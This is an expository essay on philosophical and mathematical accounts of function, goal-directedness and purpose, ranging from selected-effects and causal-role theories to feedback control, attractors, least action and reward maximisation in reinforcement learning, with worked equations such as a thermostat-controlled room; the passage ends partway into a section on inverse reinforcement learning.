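# Explaining functions and purposes with mathematical models built from parts and rules

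## What functional explanations claim and what a mathematical account must reproduce

A functional explanation accounts for part of a system by citing what the part is for. Hearts are for pumping blood. The contractile vacuole of a freshwater protozoan, a small sac that fills and empties, is for expelling the water that seeps into the cell, and the metal strip inside a thermostat is for gauging temperature. Physiologists, psychologists and engineers routinely make such statements. Physicists gave them up during the Renaissance, and most mathematical models of living things also leave them out. A model of a heart contains pressures, volumes and rates of flow, but not what the heart is for. Philosophers of science have not settled whether a statement of function can still be derived from such a model or must always be added from outside.

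With each beat, the heart pumps blood round the body and makes a thumping sound. Both effects are regular and follow from the same contraction, yet only the pumping is the heart's function. The history of the word gives some idea of the difference. In medieval Latin, *functio* meant the exercise of a public office, and Krohs (2023), in *Function*, connects the biological sense with this older one. An office exists within a community, its holder can fill it well or badly, and a judge who neglects the job remains a judge. Mathematicians use "function" differently, for an assignment of one element of a set to each element of another. They also call this a map, which avoids the confusion.

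### Functions, goals and purposes

Everyday speech mixes three kinds of statement. A part has a *function* within something larger, as the strip does within the thermostat. A system has a *goal* when it tends towards some outcome from many starting points and despite disturbances. For example, a thermostat and its heater bring a cold room to 20 degrees, and do so again after somebody opens a window. An agent has a *purpose* when it acts for a reason, such as walking to the shop to buy bread. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, finds a relation of means to ends in all three, but adds that when scientists speak of functions, they are not calling every goal-directed system a purposeful agent. People also use "purpose" loosely for all three, which does little harm as long as nobody infers a mind from it.

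A kitchen knife has a function but no goal. It keeps its function even if it never leaves the drawer, so a thing's function cannot simply be something it does. Tugby nonetheless connects functions to goals, defending the theory that a part has a function when it contributes to a goal of the system around it. On that theory, a good account of goals would also give an account of functions.

Functions also differ from agents' reasons. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, illustrates this with the upright piece of a sundial. If a builder put it there to tell the time, "because it casts a shadow that tells the time" is a good answer to why it is there. But suppose the upright is a chunk of masonry that fell on an old zodiac mosaic when the building collapsed, and local people have used it to tell the time for centuries. It still serves to tell the time, but the answer is now false because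 nobody put it there for a reason. Hearts have no builder either, so anyone who holds that hearts exist because they pump must supply a substitute for the builder's reason.

### Three accounts of function

In 1959 the philosopher Carl Hempel tried to deduce a trait's presence from its function by logic alone. In his example, normal vertebrates have circulating blood and hearts circulate blood, so a normal vertebrate has a heart. The deduction fails because something else might circulate the blood. Strengthening the premise to "only hearts circulate blood" makes the argument valid, but that premise is false, since surgeons have kept vertebrates alive with artificial pumps. From circulation one can infer only that something circulates the blood.

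Larry Wright changed the discussion in 1973 by proposing that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, describes much of the literature of the next twenty years as refinement of this idea, some of it by writers who resisted that description. The definition raises the puzzle of how a heart's pumping could bring about that very heart. Karen Neander answered it by separating the type from its instances: this heart exists because earlier hearts pumped, and their pumping helped the animals that had them to survive. Ruth Millikan reached a similar result through descent. Although hearts do not reproduce themselves, the animals' reproduction makes the hearts of a lineage a family. On this *selected effects* account, the function of a member is the effect that its ancestors had and that helped cause the member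 to exist.

The great strength of the historical account is that it explains malfunction. A heart that cannot pump still belongs to the family of hearts, and the family's history sets the standard it fails to meet. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, argues that definitions without history fail on items that cannot do what they are for.

The standard objection is that William Harvey described the heart's pumping in the early seventeenth century and knew nothing of natural selection, so selection can hardly be part of what he meant. Millikan replies that she is offering a theoretical definition, not an analysis of what anyone means, much as a chemist who defines water by its molecule makes no claim about what earlier speakers had in mind. Neander does analyse a concept, but it is the concept of present-day biologists. Krohs weakens the objection by pointing out that Harvey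 used *functio* interchangeably with *actio* and nowhere gave the pumping as the reason the heart exists.

Cummins raised a harder objection, that selection does not explain why a protozoan has a contractile vacuole. The protozoan has one because its inherited genetic plan specifies it, and mutation alters such plans regardless of what is useful. Selection can remove organisms with bad plans but does not produce the plans. Marine protozoans have the vacuole too, although they have no excess water to expel. The strength of the objection depends on whether selection only filters variants or also helps to create them, which biologists and philosophers still dispute. Cummins does allow that selection may explain why protozoans of that sort exist at all. That may be enough for an account of why a kind of part is common in a population. Krohs points out an awkward consequence of the selection account,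 that a trait useful from its first appearance has no function until selection has acted on it.

On Cummins's *causal role* account, functions explain what a containing system can do, not why a part such as the heart is there. Consider an animal's capacity to deliver oxygen and nutrients to its tissues. Relative to an analysis of that capacity, the heart has the function of pumping when it can pump in the animal and the analysis adequately explains the capacity partly by citing the pumping. Cummins's model is an assembly line, which can produce a car because each station can do a simpler task and the tasks follow a certain order. A worker's function is whatever the explanation cites that worker as doing. One can repeat the procedure on the heart's valves and chambers, until the remaining capacities are simple enough to explain directly by physical laws.

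Critics find this too permissive, and Cummins himself supplies the best example. Every part of the circulatory system makes some sound, and together these sounds form a "circulatory noise". The heart sets the tempo of this noise by beating faster or slower, so on this analysis its function would be to throb. Cummins answers that some analyses are worth more than others. An analysis is worth more when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the capacity to be explained and different in kind from it, and when the organisation connecting the parts is complex. The noise analysis does badly on all three criteria because it only adds small noises into a larger one. Cummins admits that these criteria are matters of degree and give no sharp cutoff.

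The answer deals with the throbbing heart by appealing to what makes an explanation interesting, but a harmful process can be as intricate as a useful one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) points out that the same kind of analysis can show how a part contributes to disease or death. Some commentators count this in the account's favour. The account also excludes malfunction, because it implies that a heart with a hole in its septum that circulates too little blood to sustain life simply lacks the function.

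Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, try to keep Wright's loop without appealing to ancestors. They start from the fact that the parts of a living body maintain one another. A liver cannot form without a heartbeat, for example, and the heart soon stops if the liver is lost. On their *organisational* account, a part has a function when its activity helps to maintain the organisation of the whole and that organisation helps to produce and maintain the part. Pumping blood is a function of the heart because the blood also feeds the heart's own muscle. Making a thumping sound is not, because the sound does not help to maintain the heart. They call the loop *closure*, and they also require the system to be differentiated, with distinct parts that contribute in distinct ways. They need such conditions because they criticise Cummins's account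 for including hurricanes, in which small-scale activity also produces a large pattern. Several researchers have since put self-maintenance into mathematical form.

Ovaries are the standard difficulty for a definition of function in terms of upkeep. An animal can live without them, and in certain salmon the use of the sex organs kills the individual, so the definition seems to leave them without a function. Saborido and colleagues replied in 2011 that functions perpetuate the organisation, whichever body carries it. The heart renews the organisation in the same animal over short intervals, and the ovaries renew it in offspring over longer ones. Krohs thinks that this blurs a real difference, because an organ that begins a new organism does not take part in the mutual upkeep that made the parent an organism. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez go further and argue that once the loop passes through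 several generations, it has the historical structure that Wright described. If they are right, extending the upkeep account to cover ovaries removes much of what distinguished it from the older historical account.

In a later essay, Millikan complains that the literature keeps setting her against Cummins, although she thinks both notions of function are legitimate and overlap. Selection helps explain why a part is there, while causal roles help explain how a system does what it does. A mathematical model could well capture one and miss the other.

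### A model made of parts and rules

A *reductionist model* states parts and the rules they follow, and derives the behaviour of the whole from them. It needs a description of the possible states, a rule for how the state changes, and a calculation. The arteries provide a small example. Let P be the pressure in them, Q the rate at which the heart pushes blood in, R the resistance of the narrow vessels through which blood leaves, and C the extra volume that the elastic arteries take up for each unit of added pressure. Blood in, minus blood out, equals blood stored:

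C · dP/dt = Q − P/R

For a steady Q the solution is

P(t) = RQ + (P(0) − RQ) · e^(−t/RC)

The pressure approaches RQ from any starting value. In a resting adult, Q is roughly 90 millilitres a second, R is roughly 1 millimetre of mercury for each millilitre a second, and C is roughly 1.5 millilitres for each millimetre of mercury. With these values, the pressure settles at 90 millimetres of mercury, and half of any gap closes in about one second. The figure of 90 and the steady approach to it both follow from the parts, without anyone having put them into the model.

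No term in the equation represents what the heart is for. Q stands for a rate of flow, and it would stand for the same rate if the heart existed to make noise. If we add the equation S = kQ, which makes loudness proportional to flow, then pressure and loudness both depend on Q, and nothing in the mathematics identifies one as the function and the other as a by-product.

Larger models draw on four areas of mathematics. *Dynamical systems theory* is the study of how states change under a fixed rule, as in the artery equation. Many such systems have an attractor, a set of states that they approach from all nearby states, which looks much like having a goal.

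*Optimisation* starts from an objective function, a quantity that depends on some choice, and finds the choice that makes it largest or smallest. If a system behaves as the calculation predicts, its purpose may seem to be maximising that quantity.

In *game theory*, each player has a payoff for every combination of actions, and the aim is to find combinations where no player would gain by changing only their own action. Evolutionary game theory, where the payoffs are effects on reproduction, is one way to write natural selection in equations.

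*Information theory* measures, usually in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Biologists and philosophers use it to make precise the idea that a gene or a signal is about something.

### Five requirements

The artery model shows what a mathematical account of function or purpose would have to add. Five requirements come out of it.

1. *Separate functions from side effects.* Pressure and loudness both follow from Q, and the account must pick out pumping and leave the thump aside. It must also exclude lucky uses: noses hold up spectacles, as Voltaire joked, but are not for that.

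2. *Allow a part to malfunction.* If a failing heart delivers 30 millilitres a second, the pressure settles at 30, far too low to sustain life for long. The equation is exactly as true as before, so the standard that the heart misses has to come from somewhere else.

3. *Let different materials serve the same function.* Q may come from muscle or from a surgeon's pump. The artery equation passes this test easily, because it contains no muscle in the first place.

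4. *Leave some systems without purposes.* A straight-sided pond that a stream fills, and that leaks at a rate proportional to its depth, obeys the same equation with depth in place of pressure. It settles at a level as reliably as the arteries do, and it is not trying to.

5. *Derive the purpose instead of taking it as an input.* Suppose that the heart's output responds to pressure by the rule Q = g(T − P), where T is a target of 90 and g sets the strength of the response. With a large g the pressure stays close to T. The model now has a goal, and it has one because the modeller typed it in.

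The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because a modeller who is allowed to write a target into the model can meet all the others at once. Given a target pressure T, pumping, unlike the thump, helps hold the pressure near T; a weak heart falls short of T; a machine may hold the pressure as well as muscle does; and the pond has no target. Cummins found that Hempel had done the same thing in words when he picked out pumping as the effect that keeps an organism in "proper working order". An organism is in working order when it can perform its functions, so the definition relies on the notion it should explain. The analysis must then either go on to ever larger containing systems or stop at a function that nobody has analysed.

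Philosophers already use similar tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories of function should usually preserve the explanatory role of functions, exclude accidental usefulness and allow for malfunction, although none of these demands is universally accepted. Tugby adds that something in the world must make true function claims true. The demand for derivation is similar but stricter. None of the five tests requires a function to explain why the part exists, because that would settle the disagreement between Millikan and Cummins in advance.

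Each of the five has critics who would reject or amend it. Cummins, Paul Davies and Arno Wouters reject the demand that an account allow for malfunction, and Davies and Wouters doubt that malfunction matters to how biologists attribute functions. Davies adds that the selected effects account cannot meet this demand, because if having the function makes something a heart, an organ that cannot pump is not a heart and so cannot be a defective one. Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that structure also helps determine what counts as a heart. Davies also sees no need for a theoretical line between functions and accidental contributions, and Christopher Boorse thinks any such line is vague because it depends on how often a part makes the contribution. Mossio and colleagues object that scientists and ordinary speakers do draw the line, which seems right but shows only that the line is useful.

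The idea that things made of different materials can have the same function is the least disputed, though a follower of Millikan would qualify it. A surgeon's pump has no ancestors among hearts, so it cannot inherit their function and would have to get one another way, such as from its makers' intentions.

Philosophers disagree more about systems without purposes. Cummins's account would let us say that a stone in a streambed has the function of eddying the water, if that were ever worth saying. Tugby thinks the water cycle and the rock cycle might well be goal-directed, so he would draw a broad boundary around systems with purposes. Defining goals in terms of feedback makes it hard to keep any boundary. Mossio and colleagues report that critics find such definitions also cover physical systems that merely settle into equilibrium.

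A follower of Cummins need not accept that purposes must be derived. On the causal role account, the investigator chooses a capacity to explain, and the functions follow from that choice. Carl Craver, who develops the account, acknowledges that the choice rests on background assumptions from outside the theory. Kant went further and held that we need the idea of purposiveness to understand organisms but are not entitled to find purposes in them. Tugby also resists the requirement, but because he takes goals to be real and irreducible, and so would expect any derivation from purely mechanical terms to fail. The requirement best suits Ernest Nagel, who believed that scientists could in principle replace talk of functions and goals with talk of mechanisms. *Functions* (Bigelow and Pargetter, 1987) considers, among other responses, the eliminativist view that functions do not fit the scientific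 picture of the world and therefore do not exist, which would mean that the artery equation leaves nothing out.

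## Goals as states that a dynamical system returns to

Wartime work on automatic control first made the idea of a goal-directed machine precise. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but Pickering says in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the difference between the current state and some other state.

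### Steering by error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines behaviour as any change of an object relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is purposeful when one may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A clock runs in an orderly way but towards no final condition. People can fire a gun for a purpose or at random. A target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, turns according to how far off course it is at each moment. The paper reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled in this way. Such control does not require the future to act on the present, because it responds to the current error.

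A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the movement. The paper classes the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although it also suggests that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback.

Feedback can also keep a system from reaching its goal. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal in the opposite direction, and swing more and more widely until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands swing further and further as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. This condition is called "purpose tremor", and according to *The Things We Do*, that name is the only mention of purpose in the index of Wiener's later book *Cybernetics*.

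In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected to almost every step of the argument. He noted that, by the definition he was criticizing, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever things around it move. His more serious complaint was that nobody can say what the goal of an inanimate process is without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A compass needle knocked aside swings back to north as reliably as the torpedo turns towards its target.

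Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of a car chasing a man down a road if mechanical controls steered it instead of a driver. They answered the charge of covertly relying on human purposes by arguing that a machine's goal can differ from its designer's, as when a weapon persistently pursues the wrong targets. They largely conceded the objection about the compass. The needle is passive, since the magnetic field supplies its energy, but they thought it desirable to call its motion purposeful, with the resting position as the goal. This makes their view consistent, but it then fails the fourth requirement, that some systems should have no purposes.

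Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, thinks the compass is a misleading example. The outside field alone determines where the needle rests, whereas a feedback device compares a signal with an internal reference value. He takes from William Powers the idea that such a device acts on the outside world only to keep its own reading constant. The proposal clearly separates the two cases, but von Glasersfeld accepts that the user sets a thermostat's reference value, so the goal is still an input.

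### Persistence, plasticity and independence

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), described a pattern he called *directive correlation*. It has four elements: an earlier circumstance, a response, a state of the environment, and an outcome. For an anti-aircraft gun, these are the aircraft's earlier course, the direction of the gun, the aircraft's position when the shell arrives, and a hit. The gun's direction and the aircraft's position are directively correlated if a different earlier course would have changed both and still led to a hit, while the direction suited to one course would have missed an aircraft that had flown the other. Both the snake's strike and the torpedo's pursuit fit this pattern, because it does not require feedback during the movement.

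Ernest Nagel built his account on two features. A system is *plastic* if it can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points, and *persistent* if it changes its behaviour to compensate for disturbances. Sommerhoff later gave an example of both, which von Glasersfeld retells. A rat that has learned its way through a maze will swim to the food if the experimenter floods the maze, so it must have learned more than a chain of muscle movements.

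Nagel's formal version, as Tugby reconstructs it, starts from a system in some state G. A *primary variation* is a change in one part that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is directively organised towards G if the other parts then change in ways that keep it in G or bring it back. For example, when the blood holds too much water, the kidneys, muscles and skin alter their activity. A system is more strongly directed if it can compensate for a wider range of variations.

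A ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, but Nagel did not want to say it had a goal. He therefore added that the variables must be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment must not fix the value of another at that moment. A Watt governor, the device with spinning arms that regulates a steam engine, meets this condition because any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms when the governor is detached from the engine. The ball fails it because, by the laws of motion, its displacement fixes the restoring force.

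### The heated room

A room with a heater shows how these ideas fare in an equation. Let T be the indoor temperature and T_out the outdoor temperature, both in degrees, and let u be the rate at which the heater warms the room, in degrees an hour. With time in hours and a suitable thickness of wall,

dT/dt = −(T − T_out) + u

The first term is the heat lost through the walls. With the heater off, the room's temperature approaches the outdoor temperature, whatever its starting value. The outdoor temperature is the room's *attractor*, which here is a single state. The attractor's *basin* is the set of starting states from which the system approaches it, which here includes every temperature.

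Now add a thermostat with its dial at 20. Under *proportional control* the heating is proportional to the error, say u = 4(20 − T), with negative values meaning that the device cools. The equation becomes

dT/dt = T_out + 80 − 5T

and the room comes to rest at (T_out + 80)/5. On a day when it is 0 degrees outside, that is 16 degrees, and on a day when it is 10 degrees outside, it is 18. The room never reaches 20 on either day. At 20 the heater would be off while the walls went on losing heat, so the room has to stay below the target to keep the heater running. Replacing the 4 by 99 brings the cold-day figure up to 19.8 but does not remove the gap.

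A *Lyapunov function* assigns each state a number that falls along every path towards the attractor and is lowest at the attractor. On the cold day, one such function is V = (T − 16)², which satisfies dV/dt = −10V. The squared error that a user of the thermostat would care about, (T − 20)², is not a Lyapunov function, because it rises from 0 to 16 as a room that starts at 20 cools to 16.

*Integral control* removes the gap. The heater's output now changes for as long as there is any error:

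du/dt = g(20 − T)

Here g is a positive number. The output can stay constant only when T is 20, so the room can't settle at any other temperature. The output settles at 20 degrees an hour on the cold day and 10 on the milder one, and the room reaches 20 degrees on both. The output is a running total of past errors, and it stops changing once it exactly offsets the heat loss. Some bacteria use the same arrangement to steer.

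Integral control can make the room's temperature oscillate. If g is above one quarter, the temperature overshoots 20 and swings around it before settling. If the thermometer also takes about an hour to catch up with the room, any g above 2 makes the swings grow, like those of the hand with the glass in Rosenblueth and colleagues' example.

The attractor coincides with the target under one controller but not under the other, so a goal cannot simply be an attractor if proportional thermostats have goals. The heating rule alone does not identify a goal either, although the number 20 appears in it in both cases. The expression 4(20 − T) also gives the heat that would flow into the room through a thin partition from a large cellar at 20 degrees, so a room with such a cellar and no thermostat obeys the same equation, term for term. Nagel's independence condition does distinguish the two rooms.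 If the thermometer is disconnected, the heater can run at any rate at any room temperature, whereas a law of physics ties the flow through the partition to the difference in temperature. But applying the condition requires knowing what the parts are, and the equation for T does not contain that information.

Independence and feedback together still admit too much. Suppose that the number of foxes F on an island changes with the number of rabbits R according to

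dF/dt = F(R/1000 − 0.5)

Foxes increase when there are more than 500 rabbits and decline when there are fewer. If the two populations settle at steady levels together, there must be 500 rabbits. Richer grass eventually leads to more foxes and the same number of rabbits, much as a colder day leads to more heating and the same temperature. This is integral control of the rabbits by the foxes, except that the number of foxes changes by multiplication rather than addition. At any moment, any number of foxes is compatible with any number of rabbits, so Nagel's condition holds. Few people would conclude that the island, or anything on it, has the goal of keeping 500 rabbits. The example meets the fifth requirement, since nobody entered the 500 directly, but fails the fourth.

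Malfunction is also a problem. Suppose the thermometer in the integral controller reads three degrees low. The room settles at 23, which is now the attractor, so if goals are attractors, the goal has moved to 23. Powers's version doesn't identify a fault either, because the reading is exactly 20 and the device is keeping constant what it is supposed to. To call this a fault, one has to say that the thermometer is for measuring the room's temperature, which is the kind of statement the account was meant to explain.

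### Absent goals and several end states

Critics soon noticed that systems can pursue goals they never reach. A missile may chase a decoy, and chemists may search for an element that does not exist. The second case is harder for Nagel, whose account requires alternative routes to the goal, because no route leads to finding a nonexistent element. Feedback accounts face a further difficulty if, as the 1943 paper supposed, the correcting signals must come from the goal, because a nonexistent element sends no signals. In dynamical terms, the chemists' behaviour has no attractor at the state of having found the element.

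Israel Scheffler added the difficulty of multiple goals. A cat that waits at a mousehole would also go to a bowl of cream if one were there. Its behaviour adapts to either goal, yet it is waiting for the mouse. The attractor account faces a similar difficulty with the equation dx/dt = x − x³, which has two attractors, at −1 and +1. The starting point determines which one the system approaches. If both are goals, then a coin that can land on either side also has two goals. If only the one the system approaches is a goal, the system can never fail. Tugby's example is a baby whose parents sleep through his crying. He may have been crying for milk, play or a cuddle, and since none of these followed, his behaviour does not determine which.

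Every animal eventually dies and stays dead, so over a long enough time death is the attractor, and equating goals with attractors would make death the animal's goal. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, avoid this result by treating goals as transient attractors, which form and dissolve as an organism acts. A hungry animal heads for food until it has eaten, and then the attractor disappears. This fits the way goals come and go, but the account also needs something to distinguish goals from other states in which the system temporarily settles. Barandiaran and Rama look for that distinction in how the organism maintains itself.

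Another response to the ball in the bowl is to accept that it is goal-directed. Tugby suggests that if directedness comes in degrees, one could say that the ball has a little of it and a homing missile a great deal, since the ball recovers only from disturbances that leave it inside the bowl. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, are similarly wary of forcing such subjects into either-or questions. Such a scale is coherent, but it weakens the fourth requirement, which would then be met as long as some systems had very little purpose, and it places the fox island fairly high.

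### A quantity that always falls

Steadily reducing some quantity is too easy a test of whether a system has a goal, as the mathematician Charles Conley showed in the 1970s. His theorem applies to any system that changes continuously under a fixed rule and whose possible states form a closed and bounded region. Some of these states are recurrent, meaning that the system can return to them if we allow arbitrarily small nudges on the way. It leaves all other states for good. Conley proved that there is always a continuous quantity that falls while the system is in a non-recurrent state and stays constant on each connected group of recurrent states.

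Any system that settles down has a quantity that always falls as it does so. The theorem therefore covers the leaking pond, and it would also cover a model of a rusting nail. For the pond, one such quantity is the square of the distance from the resting depth. The quantity is not unique, because its cube falls whenever it does. In a frictionless pendulum, which never settles, every state recurs and the quantity never changes. Finding a quantity that an organism always reduces therefore shows only that the organism settles towards something, which was already clear from the dynamics. The same caution applies to the free energy principle, which describes living things as minimising a statistical quantity.

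The integral thermostat shows how far such a quantity can be from the goal. When the room overshoots, the squared error rises and falls several times. What never rises is

g(T − 20)² + (u − u*)²

where u* is the output at which the heater finally settles. Half of this expression concerns the heater's output, which nobody in the room cares about. A falling quantity is better evidence of a goal if one can specify it before knowing the dynamics, as one can read the 20 off the dial. But then the target is an input again.

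### Targets, fields and exported information

Alex Flint, in *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger basin, despite perturbations along the way. The definition applies to the whole system, without first dividing it into an agent and the thing the agent works on. The integral thermostat fits this definition, since the room returns to 20 after somebody opens a window. Flint accepts that a ball in a valley also qualifies, but he distinguishes it from more agent-like systems partly by how easily it can be redirected. Turning a dial changes the room's target temperature, but changing where the ball settles requires reshaping the valley.

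The dial also shows that the definition requires a choice about which changes count as perturbations. Turning the dial perturbs the system too, and the room does not recover from it. If the dial's position is part of the system's state, each setting has its own resting state, and none of these attracts the others. To say that the target is 20, we have to count opening a window as a perturbation and turning the dial as a change of target. Nagel has to make a similar decision about which primary variations to consider. Flint's definition still excludes the chemists searching for their element, because no starting point leads to the target.

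In the biologist Daniel McShea's *field theory*, a goal-directed thing is guided by a larger structure that surrounds it. A bacterium swimming towards food is inside a chemical gradient, which redirects it wherever it strays within the gradient. This explains both persistence and plasticity without assuming that the bacterium has a plan. Yet a gradient that attracts one kind of bacterium may repel another, so the field alone does not determine the goal. Similarly, the air in the room carries the present temperature to the thermometer, but the target of 20 degrees is set on the dial. The theory also has difficulty with goals that do not exist, because a nonexistent element has no field around it. McShea treats human wants as fields within the brain. This may cover the chemists, but the theory still needs an account of what makes a brain state a want for that element.

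Flint and McShea describe how systems reach their goals. In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) considers what must happen elsewhere when they do. If many starting states lead to one final state, the final state no longer shows where the system began. Suppose the room's initial temperature was equally likely to be any of 32 whole degrees. Learning it would have given 5 bits of information, but once the room has settled, its temperature reveals none of this. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so the information must have moved outside the system, for example into the motion of the air outdoors.

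Samengo's main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper who lets gas molecules pass from the right-hand chamber to the left but never back. The gas ends up on the left from any starting arrangement, so it appears to have the goal of shrinking. But the demon has to remember what each molecule did. If its memory is counted as part of the system, no information is lost and the entropy, a measure of how many arrangements are possible, stays the same. Samengo concludes that a goal-directed agent exists only relative to an observer who draws the system's border in the right place. To reach its goal repeatedly, the agent must also absorb order and expel disorder, so it needs something like a metabolism.

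The first half of this argument holds for any system with an attractor, so it applies equally to the pond, whose final depth doesn't depend on its starting depth. Samengo accepts the consequence that any local fall in entropy is enough for an observer to ascribe a goal. The essay suggests that in practice observers do so only when the source of order is not evident or would take too much effort to represent. The difference between the thermostat and the pond then depends on the people describing them rather than on the systems. The converse claim, that entropy must fall whenever a system pursues a goal, is doubtful. A dealer who shuffles a new pack starts from one known order and aims to leave the cards in any of an enormous number of orders. The final states outnumber the starting ones, which is also a problem for Flint's small target set.

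### Tugby's case against reduction

Nagel wanted to reduce goals to mechanism, and his general theory of reduction sets the standard for doing so. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, explains that the core of such a reduction is to add definitions of the higher-level terms to the lower-level theory and then deduce the higher-level theory from the result. He argues that this can work even for systems made of different materials, because a definition can pick out a pattern, as "locked" does for padlocks with keys and for combination locks. Reducing goals to mechanism therefore depends on whether some pattern of states and rules can define "goal".

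Tugby doubts it, mainly because some goals are never reached. He uses Scheffler's example of a dog that is trapped in a cave and paws at the door. We can't define the dog's goal by saying that the dog would have left if the door had opened, because that may be false. If it were freezing outside, the dog might feel the cold on its nose and stay in, even though it had been pawing to get out. Adding "provided that its goal did not change" makes the definition circular. So does adding "in ideal conditions", because the ideal conditions are those in which nothing alters or thwarts the dog's goal.

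Tugby's deeper question is what makes such conditional statements true. If the dog would leave because leaving is its goal, the statement depends on the goal and the reduction fails. Otherwise, something other than a goal must make the statement true. Another repair puts a representation of the goal inside the system, such as the position of the thermostat's dial. Tugby replies that representing something nonexistent seems to require intentionality, the way thoughts are about things, and that this notion may itself be teleological. He thinks it is probably only a metaphor when applied to a thermostat. He prefers to ground many goals in the powers of things, though he admits he cannot rule out a successful reduction.

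For the heated room, at least, the wiring and the laws of heat make it true that the heater would have run harder on a colder day, and neither involves a goal. But Tugby's account becomes circular again when the thermometer reads three degrees low. The wiring then makes it equally true that the faulty device would bring the room to 23 degrees on any day of the year. To say that the goal is still 20, one has to set those facts aside because the thermometer is not doing what it is for. Tugby's theory of functions defines what a part is for by the goal it contributes to, so that reason already assumes the goal.

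## Purposes as quantities that a system maximises

A thermostat's dial sets one temperature as the goal, whereas an objective function gives every outcome a number. It can therefore express a compromise, such as accepting a slightly cooler room for a much smaller fuel bill. The oldest example of interpreting such a number as a purpose comes from physics.

### Least action

In the 1740s Pierre Louis Maupertuis proposed that nature always minimises a quantity he called action, and he took this as evidence of a wise creator. In the modern version, the action of a path is the integral over time of kinetic energy minus potential energy. For a free particle of unit mass, this is the integral of half the squared speed.

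Suppose the particle is at 0 at time 0 and at 1 at time 1. On the path x = t the speed is always 1, so the action is 0.5. On the path x = t² the speed is 2t, and the action is the integral of 2t², which is about 0.667. Any path between the same ends has the form x = t + h(t), where h is zero at the start and the finish, and its action is

½ ∫ (1 + dh/dt)² dt = ½ + ½ ∫ (dh/dt)² dt

The last term is never negative, so steady motion has the least action.

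The particle may seem to compare whole paths with its destination in view, but a local law produces the same motion. Take three successive positions a, b and c, separated by equal short times τ. With a and c fixed, the action over the two steps is

(b − a)²/2τ + (c − b)²/2τ

which is smallest when b is halfway between a and c. The particle therefore covers equal distances in equal times, as Newton's first law requires. A path can be the best overall only if every short stretch of it is the best between its own ends, so the condition on the whole path reduces to a condition on neighbouring moments. The local law needs only the starting position and velocity. In the action calculation, the physicist has to supply the destination.

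The word "least" is also wrong in general. Consider a mass on a spring, in units where its acceleration is −x and its period is 2π. Take a stretch of its actual motion that lasts a time T, and add a small bump ε sin(πt/T), which is zero at both ends. The action changes by

ε² (T/4)(π²/T² − 1)

This is positive when T is less than π (half a period) and negative when T is greater. Over a stretch of 4 time units, the bump lowers the action by about 0.38ε². Rapid wiggles still raise the action, so the actual motion neither minimises nor maximises it. The only property that holds for every duration is that the change in the action is zero to first order in ε. Anyone who claims that the spring moves so as to minimise its action has to explain why it stops doing so after half a period.

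A quantity that a system minimises is as easy to find as one that always falls. For any system with the rule dx/dt = f(x), the integral of (dx/dt − f(x))² over time is zero for motions that obey the rule and positive for all others. A leaking pond minimises this integral when f describes how it leaks. If somebody widens the crack, f changes and the pond minimises the new integral equally well, so this objective cannot identify a fault. The action used in physics is far more useful because one recipe covers a great range of systems. That is a good reason to use it for writing down laws, but it is not evidence that particles have goals.

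### Objectives that fit any behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, an agent is in some state at each step and takes an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent's policy is optimal if it maximises the expected total reward. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current step, not on earlier ones. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that all we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising an expected total of this kind.

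If the reward is the same constant at every step, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal. A constant reward does not favour what the agent did over the alternatives, but a reward of 1 for exactly the history that occurred and 0 for any other does. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives a step-by-step version for any fixed policy that does not involve chance, in which the agent receives +1 whenever it takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it does not. Anything we can describe as acting therefore maximises some reward, so we learn nothing about a system from the claim that it does.

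*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives some absurd examples of goals. A broken thermostat that always signals 20 degrees has the goal of sending that signal, and a rock may have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. The paper concludes that we need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary. The first conclusion seems right, but the second does not follow from it, because we can compare principles by checking whether the goals they assign in one situation predict behaviour in another. Some researchers also measure how much better a system does on an objective than it would by chance.

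### Inferring an objective from behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, start from a policy and ask which rewards would make it optimal. The answer is a set of inequalities requiring that, in every state, following the policy is worth at least as much as taking any other action once and then returning to the policy.

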